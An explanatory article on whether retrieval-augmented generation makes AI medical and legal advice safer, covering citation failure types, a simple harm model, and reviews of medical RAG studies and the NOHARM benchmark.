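# Does retrieval make AI health and legal advice safer, or only more convincing?

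## What is retrieval grounding, and how can advice built on sources cause harm?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which answers from them. Language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text from patterns they learned in training. An answer that comes from training alone, without retrieval, is called closed-book. Developers often call the use of retrieved passages "grounding" the answer. The model usually adds citations so that readers can look up where a statement came from. Search engines' AI summaries, clinical question-answering tools and legal research assistants all work this way.

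*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) named the method. Language models of the time could not show where their statements came from, and there was no good way to update the information they held. The RAG models also wrote more specific and more factual text than a comparable model without retrieval. Medicine adopted the method for much the same reasons. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) explains that guidelines and drug information change constantly, and that clinicians need evidence to check as well as a recommendation. Lawyers mainly wanted fewer invented cases. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a paper on checking legal citations, reports that retrieval, database lookups and self-correction by AI agents have made fabricated citations less frequent.

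### From a question to a cited answer

A user of the website Stack Exchange asked how much vitamin A is in one gram of fish oil. The answer matters because too much vitamin A is toxic, and cod liver oil, which sounds like the same product, contains far more of it. In spring 2026, Seo, Jeong and colleagues put this and 11,199 other questions to ten search-connected models in *Verified Misguidance* (2026).

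In a system with its own document collection, the builders choose documents (here, perhaps, fact sheets on supplements, journal papers and dietary guidelines) and software splits them into passages before anyone asks a question. Splitting can separate a passage from the context needed to find or understand it. For *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline like those companies use and traced its mistakes to the stages that caused them. When they asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the system missed the passage with the answer because that passage referred only to "the country". Similarly, if the heading "Cod liver oil" in a fact sheet lands in one passage and the vitamin A table in the next, the table no longer shows which oil it describes.

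An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The question goes through the same conversion. The system compares the question's vector q with each passage's vector d, typically by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In an invented example with only two numbers per vector, the question is (3, 4), a passage on cod liver oil is (4, 3) and a passage on ordinary fish oil capsules is (0, 5). The cosines are 24/25 = 0.96 and 20/25 = 0.80, so the cod liver oil passage ranks first. The score measures how close a passage is in meaning to the question, not whether the passage is true, current or about the right product.

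The system keeps the top k passages from this ranking; Kim and colleagues set k at 16. Some pipelines, including Leung and colleagues', add a second model that reorders the candidates before the final selection. The system then puts the selected passages into the prompt, the text that the language model receives, along with the question and usually an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them.

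The model then writes its answer, but nothing in this step forces a sentence to match the source it cites. The model can mix the retrieved passages with what it learned in training, misread them, or cite a passage that does not support the sentence. Assistants connected to the web work similarly, but they draw on whatever a search engine returns instead of a prepared collection. Of the citations that Seo and colleagues could evaluate, 29% led to blogs and social media and 21% to company pages, compared with 18% to official institutions and 9% to research.

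### Five ways for advice to fail

A fabrication is a claim or a source that the model invented. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, according to a public database cited in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Searching the web does not always prevent fabrication. An English prosecutor who decided to continue a case against a child relied on a 2024 decision, *R v J*, that does not exist. The Guardian understands that it came from an AI answer during an internet search, according to *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Fabrication also occurs in medicine. When Leung and colleagues asked their system to summarise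 a patient's past history from hospital records, it reported Parkinson's disease with tremors, but the man had been generally healthy until his present symptoms began.

An unsupported citation points to a real source that does not contain what the answer attributes to it. In the study by Seo and colleagues, one model was asked whether probiotics protect people who swim in dirty water. It cited a probiotic seller's blog post for the statement that daily probiotics strengthen the body against germs that survive chlorine, but the post was about the toxicity of pool chemicals and contained none of six key terms from the model's sentence. In law, *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI-written research reports on Chinese law, describes a report that said a court had viewed a clause in a family property agreement as a gift contract. A litigant had argued this, and the court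 had rejected it. Careless repairs can also turn a fabrication into an unsupported citation. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which opponents objected to invented quotations, and counsel refiled the brief without the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

The boundary of this category is less sharp than the examples suggest, because a citation that does not strictly support a claim may still accompany a fair inference. Seo and colleagues found that 30.6% of citations distorted their source. They count among these an answer that put Covid-19 survival at "about 99.4%" and cited an archived page of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The figure does not appear on the page, but the page estimates 921,000 deaths among 146.6 million infections. That is a death rate of about 0.6%, so a reader could calculate the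 survival rate.

Advice misapplies a source when it reports the source correctly but the source concerns a different patient, place, date or question. A medical example would be giving someone who takes ordinary fish oil an accurate figure for cod liver oil. In law, the problem is typically the date. Hicks describes a test of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that were real, and could be quoted word for word, but that courts had set aside.

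Selective sourcing means that the sources are real and quoted correctly but do not represent the evidence as a whole. When asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, one model in the same Seo study copied a paragraph almost verbatim from a fitness app's marketing blog. That paragraph is harmless enough, but a hypothetical answer on supplements or weight loss assembled entirely from such pages would pass a sentence-by-sentence check and still leave out the trials that found no benefit. Similarly, a hypothetical answer to a tenant could quote three genuine rulings for landlords and omit the rulings for tenants.

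The last failure is omission, which means leaving out something the person needed to be told. An error of commission, by contrast, is recommending something harmful or inappropriate. An answer that correctly says fish oil contains almost no vitamin A, but doesn't warn that cod liver oil differs, omits the fact most likely to matter to someone who has both at home. Leung and colleagues asked a system for the sentences of two defendants, and it gave only M. Cooper's four years because the retrieved passages didn't include Y. Nelson's sentence. Omissions deserve more attention than they get, because they account for most of the severe errors that experts have found in models' medical recommendations.

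### Three questions to ask of a citation

In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an analysis of AI health misinformation, Peng and Feng (2026) separate three questions that tend to get confused when an answer lists its sources: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it fits the person's circumstances and what they intend to do. Fabricated sources fail the first test, unsupported citations fail the second, and misapplied sources fail the third.

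Li and colleagues turned a legal version of these questions into a score. They rate each citation from 0 to 1 for existence, fidelity (whether the report describes the authority faithfully) and applicability (whether the authority supports the point at hand), then multiply the three ratings. If a report cites a real statute but omits a key condition, fidelity is 0.5. If it also stretches the statute beyond its meaning, applicability is 0.5 too, and the citation scores 0.25. If any rating is zero, the citation scores zero. Their notion of applicability is narrower than Peng and Feng's third question because it covers whether the authority supports the claim, but not whether it applies to the client.

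The questions also require different amounts of judgement. When two legal experts labelled the same statute citations for Li and colleagues, they agreed on existence every time, on applicability 88% of the time and on fidelity 80% of the time. Software can answer the first question by looking up the citation. For the second, Hicks, whose organisation runs a free lookup tool for American cases, recommends reading the case carefully.

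Asking all three questions about every citation will not reveal selective sourcing or omission. Each citation can exist, support its sentence and suit the reader while the answer leaves out something it should include. Finding what is missing takes someone who knows the field, or a second search that starts from the reader's question instead of the answer.

### A simple model of harm

A wrong answer does damage only if somebody acts on it. A rough model therefore multiplies three quantities:

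harm per 100 answers = 100 × error rate × share of wrong answers that users accept × severity

The middle term measures overreliance, which means accepting wrong AI answers. The error rate should count wrong advice, not faulty citations. For example, all ten models correctly concluded on the fish-oil question that ordinary supplements contain negligible vitamin A, but 29 of their 48 citations failed Seo and colleagues' fidelity check.

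The harm from wrong advice varies widely, and a slightly wrong vitamin figure may do none. In January 2026 the Guardian reported on health advice in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. In one example, people with pancreatic cancer were advised to avoid high-fat foods. A director at the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and possibly dangerous, according to Search Engine Journal. The OECD's international monitor of AI incidents lists the episode as *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026). Google disputes the reporting and says that many of the examples rested on incomplete screenshots.

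The following numbers are invented, and severity is set at 1 so that the last column simply counts harmful outcomes.

| System | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that users accept | Harmful outcomes per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 20% | 50% | 10 |
| Retrieval, errors halved | 10% | 80% | 8 |
| Retrieval, errors down by a quarter | 15% | 80% | 12 |

Both retrieval systems are more accurate than the closed-book one, and the less accurate of the two does more harm than having no retrieval at all. The break-even point follows from the formula. Write e for the error rate and a for the share of wrong answers that users accept. With equal severity, retrieval reduces harm when

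e(retrieval) × a(retrieval) < e(closed-book) × a(closed-book)

or, after rearranging, when

e(closed-book) / e(retrieval) > a(retrieval) / a(closed-book)

For retrieval to reduce harm, errors must fall by a larger factor than acceptance of wrong answers rises. Acceptance in the table rises from 50% to 80%, a factor of 1.6, so the error rate has to drop below 20 / 1.6 = 12.5%. Differences in severity shift this threshold. If the remaining errors are 1.25 times as severe as the closed-book ones, the system with 10% errors scores 8 × 1.25 = 10, the same as the closed-book system.

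The kind of error also matters, because users catch some kinds more often than others. Suppose retrieval removes ten fabrications per 100 answers, of which users would have accepted 30%, and adds five misapplied sources, of which they accept 80%. Errors fall by half, but harmful outcomes rise from three to four. Whether citations raise acceptance is a question for trust experiments. Peng and Feng suggest they might, because when checking is laborious, seeing a citation may act as a "stopping cue" that ends the inquiry. Their paper is conceptual and offers this as a possibility.

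Trust is not bad in itself. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure reliance on AI, considers both over-reliance and under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. It defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a paper on how people use conversational agents to search for information, says that under-reliance can do as much harm as over-reliance. For example, a sceptical patient might ignore a correct warning about a drug interaction.

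Counting the harm from rejecting good advice can change which system is safer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users reject 30% of the correct closed-book answers and only 10% of the correct answers with citations. Per 100 answers, users would wrongly reject 24 from the closed-book system (30% of 80) and 8.5 from the retrieval system with 15% errors (10% of 85). If rejecting good advice does a tenth as much harm as accepting bad advice, the total harm is equivalent to 12.4 accepted bad answers for the closed-book system and 12.85 for retrieval, so retrieval is still slightly more harmful. If it does a fifth as much harm, the totals are 14.8 and 13.7, and retrieval is less harmful.

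## Does adding retrieval to the same model make its medical answers safer?

To measure how retrieval affects the error rate, researchers have to ask one model the same questions with and without retrieved passages. Comparing a search-connected product with a different chatbot can't isolate the effect, because the two differ in other ways too. Kim and colleagues ran an unusually detailed same-model comparison and found that both models they tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, did slightly worse with retrieval. Half of the 200 questions came from patients on an online consultation platform, and the other half imitated the long case descriptions of the US medical licensing exam. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgements on the retrieved passages, the citations and the answers.

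### Losses at each stage

The document collection was mostly reputable and held 23.9 million articles from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, along with clinical guidelines, textbooks, the medical reference StatPearls, and Wikipedia. Each question came with a list of must-have statements, the facts that a correct answer needs to contain. Experts counted a passage as relevant if it even partially supported one of these statements.

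Only 22% of the top 16 passages met that standard. The share was 28% for patients' questions and 15% for exam cases, where the search can match many details of the patient's history and symptoms besides the one that matters. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. Together the passages covered only 33% of the must-have statements.

The models then made poor use of the retrieved passages. Each question came with an average of about 3.5 relevant passages. GPT-4o cited 1.8 of them along with 2.6 irrelevant ones, and Llama cited 1.2 relevant and 1.6 irrelevant ones. The models produced their remaining citations from memory, and these accounted for 10% of GPT-4o's citations and 38% of Llama's. When the team looked for Llama's online, they could not confirm 77% of them. Retrieval therefore did not stop the small model from fabricating sources. About 29% of all the references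 in Llama's answers (77% of 38%) could not be confirmed, many of them with invented titles or authors, even though the prompt contained 16 real passages. The same calculation gives about 1% for GPT-4o.

The share of GPT-4o answers without a single factual error fell from 68% to 62%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. Accuracy per statement fell by only 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. A small rise in the error rate per statement can introduce errors into many answers because each answer contained about 20 statements. If 2% of statements are wrong and the errors are independent, about 67% of answers (0.98^20) contain no error. If 2.5% are wrong, about 60% do.

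The six-point drop is a net loss of 12 answers out of 200, which could be chance. Experts who rated the same statements also agreed only moderately on which were factual (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But each expert rated all four versions of an answer, so a strict rater was strict with every version. The result is weak evidence that retrieval made the answers worse, but it is hard to reconcile with a large benefit.

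The figures on completeness suggest how the damage could arise. When the model received a relevant passage and cited it, coverage of those must-have statements rose from 68.2% to 71.7% for GPT-4o and from 50.5% to 56.9% for Llama. When no passage supported a statement, coverage fell from 64.2% to 62.1% for GPT-4o and from 51.3% to 44.8% for Llama. GPT-4o also lost almost five points on statements that a retrieved passage supported but that it did not cite. With 16 passages in front of them, the models left out essential facts that they had supplied from memory without retrieval. The search missed two-thirds of the essential statements, so there were many chances for such omissions.

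### Correct statements with irrelevant citations

GPT-4o's statements were correct 95.2% of the time when it cited a passage that the experts had judged irrelevant, 97.1% when it cited a relevant passage, and 96.4% when it cited a reference from memory. GPT-4o had probably learned most of these facts in training, so irrelevant passages rarely made its statements wrong, even though it cited them.

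A citation in a GPT-4o answer therefore gave readers very little indication of whether the statement was true. Llama's accuracy depended more on the passage it received. Its statements were correct 93.8% of the time with a relevant passage and 85.5% with an irrelevant one, so a relevant citation gave some indication of accuracy for this smaller model.

In the 95.2% figure, "irrelevant" means that the passage supported none of the essential statements for the question. Such a passage could still support the side remark the model cited it for. The figure therefore shows that GPT-4o's accuracy hardly depended on finding useful passages, but it doesn't show how many of the cited passages said something other than what the answer claimed.

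Irrelevant passages did sometimes mislead the models. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people, the system retrieved material on the DC Comics character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film, and Llama described the character. That mistake is easy to spot, but others are not. Without retrieval, GPT-4o correctly judged a level of 28 ng/mL of the hormone prolactin to be normal in the case described. With retrieval, it called the same level abnormal, apparently because a passage gave 25 as the upper limit in a different context. When asked for the safest amount of Advil to take at one time, it answered 400 mg, probably because several retrieved studies had used 400 mg as a standard single dose. When someone asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, both models gave the length of the illness without retrieval and the length of the flu season with it.

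In most of these cases, the model misapplied a source. A reader who checks the cited documents will presumably find the upper limit of 25 and the 400 mg dose. In the prolactin and flu examples, retrieval replaced a correct closed-book answer with an error that is harder to catch than an invented reference.

### Filtering passages and rewriting questions

Kim and colleagues then tried two fixes. The first was a filter that discards irrelevant passages before the model reads them. Existing models did this badly without further training. GPT-4o, for example, kept only 32% of the relevant passages. The team then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on their experts' labels, but even this filter discarded about a third of the relevant passages, and about 40% of the passages it kept were irrelevant.

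The second repair is to have the model draft an answer without documents, then search with that draft instead of the original question. A search for "poison ivy" might return pages about the comic-book villain, for example, but a draft that mentions skin rashes and plant oils is less likely to. On one set of exam questions, the share of passages that the team's own filter classified as relevant rose from 13% to 32%. However, if the draft is wrong, the search may return passages that support the mistake.

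Neither repair worked consistently alone. Together they raised Llama's score from 52.8% to 64.8% on MedMCQA, a set of Indian postgraduate exam questions, and from 67.2% to 76.2% on MedQA, which comes from the US licensing exam. Llama also rose from 13.6% to 21.8% on MedXpertQA, a much harder test, and gained 6.2 points on the medical part of MMLU, a general knowledge test. Its 1.1-point gain on MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU, was not statistically significant. GPT-4o gained 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, but nothing on the other three tests, where it already scored between 86% and 93% without documents.

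These are the best results for each test among six settings for the number of passages, so a builder who must choose one in advance should expect somewhat less. They are also multiple-choice scores, and the experts did not re-examine free-text answers from the improved pipeline, so we don't know whether the repairs also restore the omitted facts or prevent mistakes like the one about prolactin.

### Results with collections built for the task

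Retrieval looks much better when the collection is small and contains the answer. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 questions based on the 156-page German guideline for oral cancer. They put these to five models, with and without retrieval from that guideline alone. An automated judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, checked the answers against the guideline for hallucinations, meaning invented details or claims that contradict the guideline or established knowledge.

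The judge found a hallucination in 42% of the closed-book answers and in 4% of those with retrieval. The rate fell steeply in every model. In GPT-5, which the team queried in July 2026, it fell from 28% to 4%. Accuracy on a five-point scale rose by 0.64 points on average. Mistral Small 3.2, a fairly small model, gained 0.94 points. The gains for DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.36) and GPT-5 (0.30) were smaller and not statistically significant.

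The team had planned to rely on three surgeons who didn't know which answers had used the guideline, but the surgeons could tell in 98.5% of cases, even after the team had removed the citations. The automated judge's scores agreed closely with the surgeons' scores, and Vollmer and colleagues concede that the judge may share the surgeons' bias. Retrieval also cut the average answer from 484 words to 264, which left less room for mistakes, but most of the improvement remained after adjusting for length. The improvement also recurred on 25 further questions about oral cancer (a drop from 32% to 1%) and on 20 questions from a guideline on jaw necrosis (from 40% to 4%).

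A bigger reservation is that some of the hallucinations behind the 42% figure must be wrong recommendation or evidence grades, which matter less to a patient than a wrong treatment. A third of the original questions asked how strongly the guideline recommends something and on what grade of evidence. A closed-book model can hardly reproduce such labels from its training, whereas the retrieved passage contains them. In an earlier round, the surgeons had flagged hallucinations in just 1.3% of Mistral's closed-book answers, while the judge later flagged 36%. The two rounds used different procedures and are not directly comparable, but a gap of that size shows that the rate depends heavily on what one counts as a hallucination.

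Wada, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation*, used a definition closer to harm, counting errors that could change a patient's management, such as a wrong dose or a missing contraindication. They chose Llama 3.2 11B because hospitals could run it on their own computers without sending patient data elsewhere. It answered 100 invented consultations about iodinated contrast media, the dyes that patients receive before many CT scans. A radiologist who didn't know which model had written which answer found eight such errors in the answers written without retrieval and none in those written with it.

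Without retrieval, the model suggested a total of 5 to 10 mL of contrast medium for a three-year-old weighing 15 kg. With retrieval, it suggested 22.5 to 30 mL, based on body weight. Without retrieval, it also failed to mention that contrast media can trigger a thyroid crisis in people with an overactive thyroid. Retrieval added that warning, which shows that it can repair omissions as well as cause them.

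Zero errors in 100 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The collection also closely suited the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted its 66 short passages on contrast media, and two radiologists revised them. The test cases also came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, along with GPT-4o and two radiologists. Three commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made no dangerous errors even without retrieval, so a hospital could have eliminated those errors in this test by switching to one of these models, if privacy rules had allowed it.

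Retrieval also produced large gains on exam questions, along with some new errors. Perkins, Anderson and Spies (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented generation salvages poor performance from large language models*, gave two models 70 questions on clinical microbiology, with and without a standard manual of the field. GPT-4 went from 50 correct answers to 63, and Claude 3 Sonnet from 41 to 65. However, three of GPT-4's seven remaining errors, and three of Claude's five, were on questions the model had answered correctly without the manual.

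One of these questions concerned a blood test that had found only early-type antibodies (IgM) against the parasite *Toxoplasma*. Without the manual, the models correctly identified this as a false positive. With it, they relied on a passage saying that IgM can appear before the later type, IgG, and did not account for IgG also appearing quite early in this infection. Perkins and colleagues thought another of the three "wrong" answers, on tests for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, was perhaps justified.

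*Feasibility of retrieval-augmented generation for large language models with Japanese input* (2026) reports smaller gains. Retrieval from a collection of 32 Japanese radiotherapy textbooks and guidelines raised GPT-4o's score from 77.0% to 84.6% on the exam for medical physicists and from 74.9% to 82.1% on the one for radiologists.

Moëll, Farestam and Beskow (2025) report in *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* that retrieval raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 52.15% to 65.57% on questions from the Swedish exam for doctors. They warn that this doesn't show better medical understanding or safety, because they made the test, knew its questions and could choose documents to match.

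The score without retrieval corresponds to 279 correct answers out of 535, the whole exam, and the score with retrieval to 320 out of 488, so the two runs apparently did not cover the same questions. If the model had got all 47 missing questions wrong, its score with retrieval would have been 59.8% and the gain less than eight points. The test also marks an answer as wrong if it lacks the letter of the chosen option, so some of the improvement may come from better formatting.

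### A guideline that did not help

Retrieval from a well-chosen document does not always improve a model's answers. Dentists give antibiotics before certain procedures to patients at high risk of infective endocarditis, a life-threatening infection of the heart. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* (Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues, 2025) tested models with retrieval on 28 true-or-false statements about this practice. The retrieved text came from the 2021 American guideline on which the statements were based. Three of the models had been scored without retrieval in an earlier study. GPT-4o scored 78.6% both times, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower with the guideline than without it.

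None of the differences was statistically significant, and with 28 statements, one changed answer moves a run's score by 3.6 points. The pattern also depended on the prompt. When it opened with "You are an experienced dentist", retrieval raised the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini and lowered only Claude's. The closed-book scores were collected earlier, so the companies may have updated the models in between. Uncertain answers and refusals also counted as wrong, so a model that became more cautious after reading the guideline would have lost points. Accuracy was lower with retrieval in two of the three comparisons, but this is weak evidence of a general effect.

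Rewthamrongsris and colleagues offer two plausible explanations for the lack of benefit. The guideline had been public for years, so it was probably already in the models' training data. It also lists the antibiotic regimens and the conditions that call for them mainly in tables, which may be harder to retrieve properly than running text. With retrieval, however, every model identified the 2021 version of the guideline as the current one, whereas in the earlier study GPT-4o had still cited outdated material from the 2007 version.

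Averages hide most of this variation. Vollmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of biomedical studies that found a pooled odds ratio of 1.35 in favour of retrieval (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so a model that is right 70% of the time has odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. Multiplying by 1.35 gives 3.15, or 75.9% right. A model that starts at 90% would reach 92.4%. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues describe this result as an improvement by a factor of 1.35, which a reader could mistake for a third more correct answers. They add that the effect varied considerably in size between clinical fields.

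### What separates gains from losses

| Study and model | Documents | Measure | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o | Millions of articles, guidelines, textbooks, Wikipedia | Answers free of factual errors | 68% | 62% |
| Vollmer and colleagues, GPT-5 | The guideline behind the questions | Answers with a hallucination | 28% | 4% |
| Wada and colleagues, Llama 3.2 11B | 66 passages on the topic | Answers with an error that could change treatment | 8% | 0% |
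| Perkins and colleagues, GPT-4 | A standard manual of the field | Correct answers | 71.4% | 90% |
| Rewthamrongsris and colleagues, GPT-4o | The guideline behind the questions | Correct answers | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| Moëll and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Documents chosen by the makers of the test | Correct answers | 52.2% | 65.6% |

Retrieval can only improve an answer if the passage contains information the model lacks. This is why weaker models tend to gain more, and why GPT-4o had nothing to gain on exams where it already scored around 90%. But a model's general ability is a poor guide to how much information it has on a narrow subject. On the 25 additional oral cancer questions, retrieval raised GPT-5's accuracy by 0.64 points and DeepSeek's by 1.24, and both gains were statistically significant. Vollmer and colleagues expect the accuracy benefit to shrink as models are trained on more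 of this material. This may already have happened for older guidelines, since GPT-5 is no longer a current model. The benefit cannot shrink in this way for guidelines published after a model's training, or for a hospital's internal protocols that were never public.

How well the collection fits the questions seems to matter at least as much. Kim and colleagues searched millions of documents on every subject, while most of the favourable studies searched a text that someone had picked for the questions. A system that holds only the oral cancer guideline cannot make errors such as confusing a plant with a film character. Restricting a web search to approved sites is meant to give some of the same protection. The favourable results are too optimistic for a general assistant, though, because a patient with a sore mouth doesn't say which guideline applies. A person or a program has to work that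 out first, and the tests skip this step.

Retrieved material can match a question so closely that the system is in effect copying the answer. In *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to work out where in the brain a seizure had begun from a description of the seizure. Their system retrieved three similar past cases with known answers instead of guideline text, and it also shuffled the order of the options. Scores rose for six of the seven models, but only one gain passed the stricter of two statistical tests. The team also ran a simple program that used no language model and took its answer from the most similar cases, and it scored 55.7 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure. The score fell to 50.4 when the team kept identical descriptions from appearing in both the test questions and the stored cases, and to 49.0 when they did the same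 for cases from the same publication. Part of the program's original score therefore came from finding near-copies of the question.

Even when the collection contains the right document, the search still has to find the right passage. In the oral cancer test, the top five passages included the relevant guideline section 92% of the time. When the team gave DeepSeek the correct section, its accuracy reached 4.96 out of 5 and the hallucinations disappeared. Better search methods may therefore recover some of the losses that Kim and colleagues saw. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025) describes a method that breaks a radiology question into possible diagnoses and searches a reference site for each. In tests on 25 models, including GPT-5, the method consistently raised diagnostic accuracy. But even good text can distract a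 model. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding material from a leading medical textbook changed models' accuracy by between −10.3% and +1.9%.

Nearly all of these tests use one question at a time, but people talk to chatbots at length. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in clinical practice*, built a system on a European heart disease guideline and asked it a question about blood-thinning drugs after bypass surgery. They repeated the question 100 times, first with no earlier conversation and then after 10 to 50 exchanges on related topics. The hallucination rate was 5% with no earlier conversation and 40% after ten exchanges, and it stayed between 37% and 44% after that.

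The cause appears to be that the system searched for passages using the earlier conversation as well as the new question, so the results drifted towards earlier topics. In one example, it returned advice for patients who had received a stent and needed an anticoagulant, although the question concerned bypass patients who didn't need one. Jung and colleagues recommend keeping the conversation separate from the retrieved documents so that the search can focus on the latest question.

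The rise from 5% to 40% is limited evidence that the answers became more dangerous. It comes from one question and one small model, gpt-5-mini, with GPT-5 as the judge. The judge counted an answer as a hallucination if the retrieved text did not support it, whether or not it was correct. In the published example, the answers before and after ten exchanges recommend the same dose of aspirin for life and twelve months of the same second drug after a heart attack. The judge objected to the later answer because it also gave two recommendations official grades that were not in the retrieved text. The test also did not include a model without retrieval, which might have deteriorated just as much or not at all.

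### Which studies measured harm

In these studies, only Wada and colleagues defined errors by their possible effect on a patient, and they relied on invented cases and one radiologist. Kim and colleagues had doctors check facts and omissions, but their totals count a wrong detail about a hormone's chemistry the same as a wrong dose. Vollmer and colleagues used hallucinations as their main safety measure without grading the consequences. The Swedish, Japanese and microbiology studies measured only accuracy. The antibiotic study also measured the models' consistency and speed. Jung and colleagues measured whether the source supported the answer.

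In *Re: Evaluating RAG-LLMs for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, a letter responding to the antibiotic study, Mourão and Juliasse (2026) argue that a more accurate model can even be less safe. They point out that withholding antibiotics from someone with an artificial heart valve does a different amount of harm than giving them to someone at low risk. They want future tests to count undertreatment and overtreatment separately.

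A model's accuracy can rise even as the total harm from its errors increases. In an invented example, a closed-book model makes six errors on the 28 statements. Five would lead to unnecessary antibiotics and one to withholding them from a patient who needs them. With retrieval, it makes five errors, three of the first kind and two of the second. Accuracy rises from 78.6% to 82.1%, but if withholding antibiotics is ten times as harmful as giving them needlessly, the weighted harm also rises, from 15 to 23. The NOHARM benchmark avoids this problem by grading medical recommendations by the harm they could do.

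## Do clinical products built on retrieval make fewer harmful recommendations?

Several companies offer doctors search tools that answer clinical questions from the medical literature. In 2026, researchers from a Stanford and Harvard network tested four of these tools alongside 20 general-purpose models on NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine). The four clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error. This is good evidence that the tools are comparatively safe on cases like those tested, but much weaker evidence that retrieval is the reason.

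### How NOHARM scores harm

The cases come from Stanford Health Care, where primary care doctors can send a specialist a written question about a patient. Physicians picked 149 candidates from 4,356 of these consultations and changed enough details to hide the patients' identities. Specialists then reviewed the cases, and the final set has 100 base cases, ten from each of ten specialties. The specialists also chose ten small changes to each case that should not alter the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history. This produced 1,000 variants.

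To build the marking scheme, the team asked eight language models for both good and bad recommendations on every case. It merged their 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 distinct actions, about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means a doctor should recommend the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less means recommending it is an error of commission. Actions rated 4 to 6 are debatable. Errors are mild at ratings of 3 and 7, moderate at 2 and 8, and severe at 1 and 9, but an error counts as severe only if all three physicians put it in that tier.

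A language model grades each answer by listing the actions in it and matching them to the rated ones, and a second model reviews the result. On 1,410 test labels, agreement between this grading and physicians was 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, about the same as the physicians' agreement with each other (0.78).

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the immunotherapy drug nivolumab. The reaction has passed, her next dose is due in two weeks, and she wants to continue. GPT-5.5 advised holding the dose, referring her urgently to an allergy specialist and ordering blood tests, among other steps, and the automated marker found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, included as an example of a weaker answer, advised giving preventive medication and then a slower infusion. The table grades four of these actions. The ratings are invented, but the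 weights (1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe) are NOHARM's.

| Action | Rating | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the next dose | 9 | 24 | Included | Severe omission |
| Refer urgently to an allergy specialist | 8 | 8 | Included | Moderate omission |
| Order baseline blood tests | 7 | 1 | Included | Mild omission |
| Give the next infusion after preventive drugs | 1 | 24 | Not recommended | Severe commission |

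Two weighted measures follow from such a table. Recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the answer covers, and precision is the share of its rated recommendations that are appropriate. NOHARM's main score, F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5.5 scores 100% on these four actions and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0%. A third answer that recommended holding the dose and ordering the blood tests but omitted the referral would have a precision of 100%, a recall of 25/33 = 76%, and an F1 of 86%. It would still get full marks on a test that checked only whether its statements were true.

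### Most severe errors are omissions

Across the systems, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained at least one severe error, and more than 80% of severe errors were omissions. LiSA, a tool from the medical publisher AMBOSS, had the lowest rate, according to AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026). Differences among the four clinical tools (LiSA, OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask and Glass Health) were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising because 2.9% is about three of the 100 base cases.

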